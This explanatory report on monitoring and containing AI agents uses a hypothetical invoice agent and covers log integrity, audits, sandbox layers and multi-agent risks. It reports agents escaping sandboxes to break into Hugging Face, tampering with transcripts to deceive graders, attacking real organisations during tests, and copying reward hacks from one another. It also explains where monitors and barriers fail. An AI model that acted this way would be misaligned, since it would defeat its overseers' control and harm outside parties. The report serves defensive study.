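The best measurements of how much computation monitoring needs come from classifiers that screen chats for dangerous requests, a simpler job than reading agent logs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that theirs added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut the classifiers' computation 40-fold compared with running a full classifier on every exchange, partly by putting a lightweight check before a more demanding one.

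For the invoice agent, running the monitor costs less than having people review its false alarms. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, a monitor that read the full context of every call would cost $190 a day, and one that read only the new text would cost about $20. Reviewing 200 false alarms takes 17 hours, which costs $667 at $40 an hour. A better monitor that cost three times as much to run could therefore save money if it halved the false alarms.

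### Protecting the log, and the people in it

An agent, or whoever controls it, may have a reason to change the audit record. The Five Eyes guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

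A company can also make tampering visible by including in each log entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody changes the account number in entry 5,000, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,001. An intruder with control of the log server could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company sends the latest one to an outside party, such as its auditor, every few minutes. The intruder can then rewrite without detection only the entries added after the last fingerprint was sent.

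This proves that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the system recorded every event. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case of missing entries. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the safety filters on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models. It also turned off the recording of flagged traffic, so reviewers saw no sign of the problem. A company can guard against this by sending a known bad request through the system each day and checking that it raises an alarm. It can also compare totals. If a bank made 2,000 payments and the log lists 1,990, ten are missing.

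A complete log is also a privacy problem. The invoice agent's log would contain suppliers' bank details, staff names and whatever people put in their emails. OpenAI warns that using agents to read the logs can also leak data. It advises companies to keep the references and decisions needed to review an action, and to minimise or redact sensitive content. But a privacy officer would want to remove the body of the email, which contained the white text.

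One compromise is to keep the emails in a separate encrypted store, with only their fingerprints in the main log. Staff open an email when an alarm justifies it. When the company deletes the email, the chain of fingerprints still holds. (The system should mix a random value into each fingerprint, or someone could discover a short item such as an account number by trying every possibility.)

The company then has to decide how long to keep the emails. A 30-day limit would protect suppliers' privacy but delete the evidence before the real supplier complained about an overdue invoice. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so with a 90-day limit it would have had no transcript to search. No retention period satisfies both privacy and auditing needs, and the choice depends on how long the company usually takes to discover its worst failures.

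### Bringing in an outside auditor

Customers depend on what the provider publishes about the model itself and on whoever checks it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit much of the harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026.

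*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers did not inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. From examples in the non-public internal version, they also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

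The distinction matters to a customer. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, the case for safety weakens with each more capable version. A method that would produce a "low risk" rating whether the risk was low or high gives the customer little new information.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of that model had already broken into outside systems during a test in January, but nobody knew until August. This shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, though it doesn't refute the review, because the incident involved a different version under different conditions.

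The auditors had more to examine in two other audits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered a different subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it shows how better access affects the evidence.

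| Audit | What the auditors could examine | What reached the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | The full review, with no redactions |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents and some staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| AI research at Anthropic | High access to internal evidence | The main conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

In these three cases, auditors with more access could publish less of what they saw. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the auditors weren't free to disclose that it had done so, whereas METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the auditors haven't verified the fixes.

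Auditors' access is improving. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced new terms on October 15 that give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and give Anthropic no veto over their risk analysis. This should make the auditors' conclusions better founded, though customers will still have to take some of the evidence on trust.

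### Counting what nobody caught

METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk applies to every monitor described here. The calculations above assumed that the invoice agent's monitor catches 99 percent of harmful calls. To check that figure, the company would need to know how many harmful calls there were, and the monitor is its main way of finding them.

The false-alarm rate is easy to measure, because harmless calls are plentiful and a person can check each alarm. Misses are harder to count because they are among the calls that raised no alarm. If one call in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 99 percent of harmful calls misses one call in ten million, while a monitor that catches nothing misses one in 100,000. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to read 300,000 unflagged calls and find nothing harmful just to rule out the monitor that catches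 nothing. At 30 seconds a call, that is 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

The company could instead plant cases by changing the payee in 300 real transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags all 300, it probably catches at least 99 percent of changes like those. But the agent's reasoning in an edited transcript wouldn't argue for the theft, and the model's own reasoning is what misled Anthropic's monitor. Known incidents make more realistic tests, but there are few of them. Anthropic's large search found all four known incidents, but a search that caught only 47 percent of such cases would still have had a 5 percent chance of finding all four.

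Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and they solve it by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Suppose that over a year the monitor finds 12 payments to thieves, suppliers' complaints reveal 10, and 8 are on both lists. The monitor caught 8 of the 10 that suppliers complained about, or 80 percent. If it caught the same share of all payments to thieves, the total is 12 / 0.8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one payment is on neither. With such small numbers, the true total could be as high as 27.

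The method assumes that a payment missed by the monitor is no more likely than any other to be missed by the suppliers. Two monitors built on similar models would badly violate this assumption, since the same persuasive reasoning could cause both to miss the same payments, and the estimate would stay at 15 however many they both missed. Complaints and bank records are better second sources because they don't depend on the agent's log, but they exist only for harm that somebody outside notices. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to another, the recipient has no reason to complain, and nobody has a good way to estimate how often that happens.

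## Containing an agent that misbehaves

Monitors miss some harmful calls and tired reviewers dismiss others, so a company also needs containment, which means limiting what the agent can do when nobody stops it. Much of this happens in a sandbox, which the harness doesn't automatically provide. OpenAI says a harness may add its own restrictions, but isolation depends on the environment the harness runs in.

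### What each layer stops

The lightest barrier is a process sandbox, in which the operating system blocks certain actions by a program. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files but change only those in its project folder, and it blocks network connections by default. It cut permission prompts by 84 percent. However, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, it restricts only the agent's shell commands, while the agent's file tools and connected tool servers run directly on the computer.

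A container can hold the whole agent, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. According to guidance from the University of Cambridge, programs have escaped containers through flaws in the shared kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and to escape it, a program must first break through a separation that the hardware enforces.

Neither barrier limits what an agent does with access it is supposed to have. The company therefore also chooses which folders the agent can see and whether it can read, change or delete their contents. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that blocks any address not on an approved list. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent then has nowhere to send what it steals. Clinton's team also keeps every credential worth stealing out of the agent's environment.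 The agent sends its requests without credentials, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds them.

| Layer | What it stops in the invoice agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Commands that change files outside the invoice folder | Actions by tools the sandbox doesn't cover |
| Container | Access to other programs on the server | Attacks on the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks on the server's kernel | Damage to any folder the company connects |
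| File limits | Reading the payroll folder | Leaks of files the agent may read |
| Approved network list | Sending supplier records to an unknown site | Misuse of approved sites, including the bank |
| Credentials kept outside | Theft of the bank credential | Payments the agent requests through the proxy |

An agent can also leak data through an approved address. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's own service. An outsider reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox worked as designed and still let the data out. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as allowing everything that can be done there. It also noticed that the software it had written itself failed, while the widely used isolation software around it did not.

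Isolating an agent makes it harder to monitor. Companies considering Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets them collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The invoice agent's blast radius

Blast radius is the harm an agent can still do after all enforced controls have worked. Clinton estimates it quickly by multiplying scope by severity. OpenAI adds a narrower measure, the maximum completed effect, which is the worst outcome the agent can cause before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

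Suppose the invoice agent pays from an account holding $12 million and can read the bank details of 3,000 suppliers. A thief uses white text to take complete control of it, and nobody notices for a day. A limit of $5,000 per payment would still let the thief take $10 million in 2,000 payments. A limit on the total works better. The payment system could allow a total of $20,000 a day to accounts that are new or that changed in the past month, and hold anything more for a clerk to review.

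| | No payment ceiling | Ceiling of $20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| **No network limits** | $10 million lost, and all 3,000 suppliers' details sent anywhere | $20,000 lost, and all 3,000 suppliers' details sent anywhere |
| **Network limits** | $10 million lost, and some details leaked through approved channels | $20,000 lost, and some details leaked through approved channels |

When a company's agent makes payments and emails confirmations, restricting it to an approved list of network destinations doesn't stop it from misspending money, because the bank has to be on the list. A spending ceiling limits those losses but doesn't protect data, which the agent could still leak by email. The company could reduce that risk by having the mail system fill in a fixed template and send it only to addresses on file.

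The ceiling limits losses whether the cause is a thief, a mistake or a misaligned model, which is why OpenAI advises placing controls close to the effect they limit. But the payment system has to keep its own record of which accounts are new, because an agent that can edit supplier records could make a thief's account look old. The ceiling also delays honest work: if five new suppliers are each owed $4,800, the fifth has to wait for the clerk. It limits only the daily loss, so the company could lose $600,000 if nobody notices for 30 days.

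### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. That was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

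The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant it to work alone. But the sandboxes could all reach a shared service inside OpenAI's network that supplied software packages and had internet access to fetch them. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off safeguards it uses for customers. It also wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests.

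OpenAI had earlier warning signs. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and some agents reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. The leaders handling the incident hadn't understood what the message board meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests on July 7.

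The next day, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new board and asked for help. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the test's published paper and believed the grading program would also check how they obtained each flag. So they looked for a way to deceive the grader, and searched Hugging Face for information about how it worked.

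OpenAI says a primary motive for the break-in was to search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. OpenAI's own finding that most agents already had the correct flag supports the second explanation. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in couldn't have improved any agent's score.

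On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the attack began the next day. About 700 agents joined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an outside customer's application on another cloud platform as a base.

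Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. That set off an alert on July 19, and OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. The company says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

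Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, again to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, all on a small scale as far as they could tell. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. A company can avoid the problem by recording each tool call on the system that receives it, where the agent can't alter the record.

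OpenAI made two wrong assumptions about isolation. It treated a sandbox without direct internet access as offline, although the sandbox could reach a service that was online. It also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes were isolated from each other, although they shared that service, which nobody had designed to keep its users apart.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines with no direct or indirect internet access, behind independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI also restricted access to the main model's weights, delayed some training, and required reasoning monitors when testing and training its most capable tool-using models.

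OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an alert went off in June and staff let the run continue. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they used its production harness and instructions. This is reassuring for customers, but it measures how likely models are to attack, not whether a barrier would stop them.

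### Two other testing failures

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic had believed that the test environment had no internet access, and told the models so, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break through any barrier to get online.

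In four of the runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other systems, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the system was real. The remaining run produced the malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

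Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell models not to use the internet, instead of telling them that they have no internet access, because that false statement had given the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

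The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

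No agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and assumed they would use it for that. It says the risk was reasonable with earlier models, but acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough. Some prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour.

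### What a 3 percent rate means

Testers can measure how often a model exploits a weak sandbox by deliberately weakening one and counting the runs in which the model uses credentials or files from outside it. For example, a model might do so in 3 percent of the test scenarios.

That sounds low, but it adds up quickly. If each run has a 3 percent chance of such an act and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is:

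1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

So it would be surprising to get through 100 runs without one.

Every test scenario contains a weakness to exploit, and most invoices don't, so multiplying 3 percent by the invoice agent's 2,000 daily invoices would overestimate the number of such acts, at 60 a day. If one invoice in 1,000 put the agent in a similar position, it would have two opportunities a day and would exploit one about every 17 days. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it could rise suddenly if someone misconfigured the server.

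The runs may not be independent either. An average of 3 percent could come from a few scenarios in which the model nearly always takes the opportunity to misbehave and many in which it never does. At a company whose work resembled one of those few scenarios, the model would misbehave much more often than the average suggests. The test might also understate the rate if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use.

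A failure rate from past runs may not apply to an agent doing different work. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't carry over to an agent that pays invoices, because the runs were cybersecurity tests and the rate depended on how many of them happened to have an open connection.

### How strong a barrier has to be

A company can't list all the flaws in its sandbox because some are still unknown, and models now find such flaws themselves. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's sandbox to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and recommends using several independent controls.

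How much extra barriers help depends on whether agents can share what they learn. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through a given barrier in one run. If 1,200 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. If each agent must also get through a second, unrelated barrier of the same strength, still working alone, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

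If the agents instead try one after another and leave notes on a message board, then once one agent gets through the first barrier, all later agents can start at the second. The chance that the group gets through both is then about 34 percent, nearly 300 times higher than without notes. A message board can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a second barrier, so a company running many agents should keep them from leaving each other notes as carefully as it keeps them off the internet.

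The calculation also assumes that the barriers have nothing in common. Two firewalls that accept the same administrator's password are effectively one barrier. Anthropic's experience suggests building on isolation software that attackers have tested for years, but even that software needs prompt updates. Anthropic says AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack from months to hours.

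### Removing a path

One reply is that a company should remove a misbehaving agent's means of doing harm instead of trying to outlast it. An obstacle that takes only time or patience to overcome, such as a long password or a limit on attempts, is weak against software that can keep trying all night. Clinton gives the example of a company worried that an agent will delete its production database. The company can take the delete action off the agent's tool list, and the agent, however skilled, can't call a tool it doesn't have.

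This is sound advice, and OpenAI followed it when it removed the package service instead of repairing it. But Clinton adds that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line could still delete the database. Removing one path helps only if no other path leads to the same place. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tried to remove the path to the internet, but OpenAI had left an indirect route open and Anthropic had never closed the direct one.

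An agent that handles invoices can't work without access to email and the bank, which is also the access a thief needs. A company can make each tool narrower, for instance by replacing "send a payment" with "pay this approved invoice to the account on file". But every such change also removes something useful. An agent that can send only a fixed confirmation, for example, can't ask a supplier about a missing order number.

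Developers can also move parts of an agent out of its sandbox to make the product more reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, but if the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the part that runs the model outside the virtual machine and kept running code inside it. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

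Strict containment interferes least with an agent's work when the agent only proposes actions. As of July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code changes submitted at Anthropic. It works in temporary virtual machines with no access to production keys, and a person reviews each change. The invoice agent could work in the same way if it only prepared payments. If it has to send them, its containment must leave it a way to do so, and the company can at best cap the amount.

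### Testing the barrier safely

Testing a sandbox requires trying to escape it, and a capable model is probably the best tester. In its August advice to testing partners, Anthropic recommends having the model first look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People should supervise the test closely, and the model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Partners should also check that every task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for workarounds.

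Each precaution has a weakness. The instruction to stop works only if the model obeys it, and the second sandbox may have the same flaw as the first if both use the same software. A test without internet access can't show whether the controls on real internet access work. Testers can instead provide an imitation internet containing decoy sites, but a model may recognise it as fake and behave differently.

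One failed escape attempt is weak evidence that containment works. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts show only that the success rate is probably below 1 percent, and at a 1 percent rate, at least one of 1,200 agents would almost certainly escape. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,200 takes about 3,600 failed attempts, and the tests must be repeated for each new model. Even then, the results wouldn't cover agents that build on one another's discoveries.

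The $20,000 ceiling on payments to a new account is much easier to test. In a copy of the payment system that moves no real money, a simple script can request $20,001 and confirm that the system won't pay more than the ceiling. The test doesn't require a dangerous model, and its result still holds if the company changes models. But the script can't discover an unknown route to the bank that bypasses the ceiling. Finding one requires a capable model instructed to look for it, so the company should run that search on an offline copy, with fake credentials and an empty account.

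## Running many agents together

A company whose invoice agent works well will probably add more agents and divide the work so that each needs little access. One agent, the reader, can look up suppliers' bank details but can't contact anyone outside the company. Another, the mail agent, answers suppliers' emails but can't open the supplier database. Each has about as little access as its job allows.

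Suppose a thief posing as a supplier writes, "Please confirm which account you have on file for us." The mail agent doesn't have the number, so it asks the reader, whose rules let it answer other agents' questions about suppliers. The reader gives it the number, and the mail agent sends it to the thief, because its rules let it reply to suppliers. Neither agent has broken a rule, and the policy decision point has approved every step. The thief now has the real supplier's account number, which would make a later request to change it more convincing.

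### Permissions that add up

If one agent can read bank details and another can send email, the two together can do both. In effect, an agent can use the permissions of every agent that answers its requests, and of every agent that answers those agents' requests. If a company's 40 agents share one message channel, any of them may be able to reach whatever the other 39 can.

The company could add a filter that blocks messages containing an account number. But if one agent passes on the first half of the number and another the second half, a filter that checks each message separately won't block either one. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested this by splitting protected records among several agents, then proposing to send the reassembled record to a forbidden destination. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking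 the pieces together let through none. Both methods allowed the same 459 of 480 permitted uses.

Zhang and colleagues constructed these cases to test the mechanism, so 413 out of 480 isn't an estimate of how often agents leak data. When models wrote the messages themselves, they reassembled a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases. The combined check also has a gap, because the system lets actions proceed when the checker can't work out which record the pieces belong to. This happened in 19 of 168 cases when 15 agents each held part of a record. Refusing all such actions would close the gap but also block some legitimate work.

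### One agent's output, another's instruction

A limit can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. If the clerk says "prepare Friday's payments, but don't send them", the invoice agent might tell its sub-agent to "process Friday's payments", and the sub-agent might send them. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, tests whether each limit set by the user still applies when the work reaches the agent that acts. It includes no attacker or misbehaving agent.

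*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends replacing free text with a fixed form at each hand-over between agents. The invoice agent's form could have a field for whether the sub-agent may send money, and ordinary software could reject any form with that field blank. This prevents omissions, but the invoice agent could still fill in the field wrongly.

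False information spreads in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two Claude models, were organising an event. o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Newer models might recover sooner, but the invoice agents would face the same problem if one of them created a blank supplier record and the others treated it as a real supplier.

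### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments were preregistered, meaning that their design and predictions were fixed in advance. They covered six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played.

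Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

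Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In these teams, 94 percent of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. This may be because a rejected cheat still contains working code that a stuck agent can use.

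To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But how far cheating spread depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, while on a second problem no other agent cheated. This difference between tasks may explain part of the gap between 44 and 2 percent, since an agent working on the second problem couldn't have had a neighbour that copied the planted cheat.

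Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. A chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating to 20 percent when the file didn't label the cheat. But 82 percent still cheated after the same warning when the file showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

### How close the experiments are to a real deployment

Many companies' agents already share something similar to the shared file, such as a code repository or a set of notes. The models were standard released versions, and their instructions clearly forbade the cheat. In an accounts department, the faulty test might be a daily target for closed invoices that counts any invoice without a delivery record as a failure. One agent might invent a delivery date to close an invoice, and the others would then see it marked "closed" in the shared log.

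Other features of the experiments make them a poor guide to how often this would happen. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem, and no honest agent could pass. Five of the six models came from OpenAI, and about 80 percent of the agents ran on one of those, GPT-5.6 Luna. The sixth model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models in general avoid copying cheats, because in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied them far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

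Google DeepMind saw something similar in a less scripted setting, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). It had 100 agents work together on 71 open problems. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the grading software, and the method for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

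Agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face break-in also copied one another. One agent, quoted by Redwood Research, reasoned that the attack was outside its task but "peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so its messages may have mainly encouraged agents that were inclined to misbehave. Redwood Research, however, thinks some agents found the board by accident. Vaid tested the effect of bad examples more directly in another experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent could see. Showing one instead of none raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra, so one example can lead many agents to cheat when they otherwise wouldn't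 have.

The experiments also suggest that starting a new session for each invoice is a simple way to limit how long a bad example affects agents' behavior, provided the new agent can't see the old log. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent.

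### Three approvers with one blind spot

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Suppose three agents must all approve a payment to a new account, and each misses 5 percent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a bad request one time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will tend to miss the same requests, and nearly one bad request in 20 will get through.

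Models from different companies err together more often than chance would predict, but not always. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to each of 400 questions. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected by chance. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together.

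A standard formula converts that correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4.

The same correlation gives a range for the payment approvers. If each misses a share p of bad requests, two of them both miss:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

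With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.56 for every pair, any two approvers both miss 2.9 percent of cases, so all three miss at most 2.9 percent. All three also miss at least 0.8 percent, because the first approver shares 2.9 points of misses with the second and 2.9 with the third but has only 5 points in total, so those shared misses must overlap by at least 0.8 points.

| Three approvers that each miss 5% | Bad requests that all three miss | If one bad request arrives each day |
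|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 in 8,000 | One gets through every 22 years |
| Error correlation of 0.56 | Between 1 in 120 and 1 in 34 | One gets through every one to four months |
| Copies with the same blind spot | Nearly 1 in 20 | One gets through about every three weeks |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because choosing between two answers differs from approving payments. A thief could also make the real figure worse by testing wordings on all three models and sending one that fools them all.

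Buying models from different companies offers limited protection against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as leading models from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found shared errors in a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve.

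Adding approvers doesn't solve it either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two statements relate, and found that together they were worth about two independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

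A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Requiring all approvers to agree avoids this problem, because an extra approver can refuse a bad request but can't outvote a refusal. However, it also means that more good requests are refused. If two approvals out of three are enough, even fully independent approvers let through one bad request in 138.

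The approvers should also vote before they see one another's opinions. *POIROT* (2026) had groups of agents vote on which part of a system had caused a failure. The agents were unanimous in 0 to 39 percent of cases when they voted separately, depending on the model and the test, and in 30 to 79 percent when they first read one another's assessments. In one test, agents that had read the assessments often settled on the wrong part because so many of the assessments had mentioned it.

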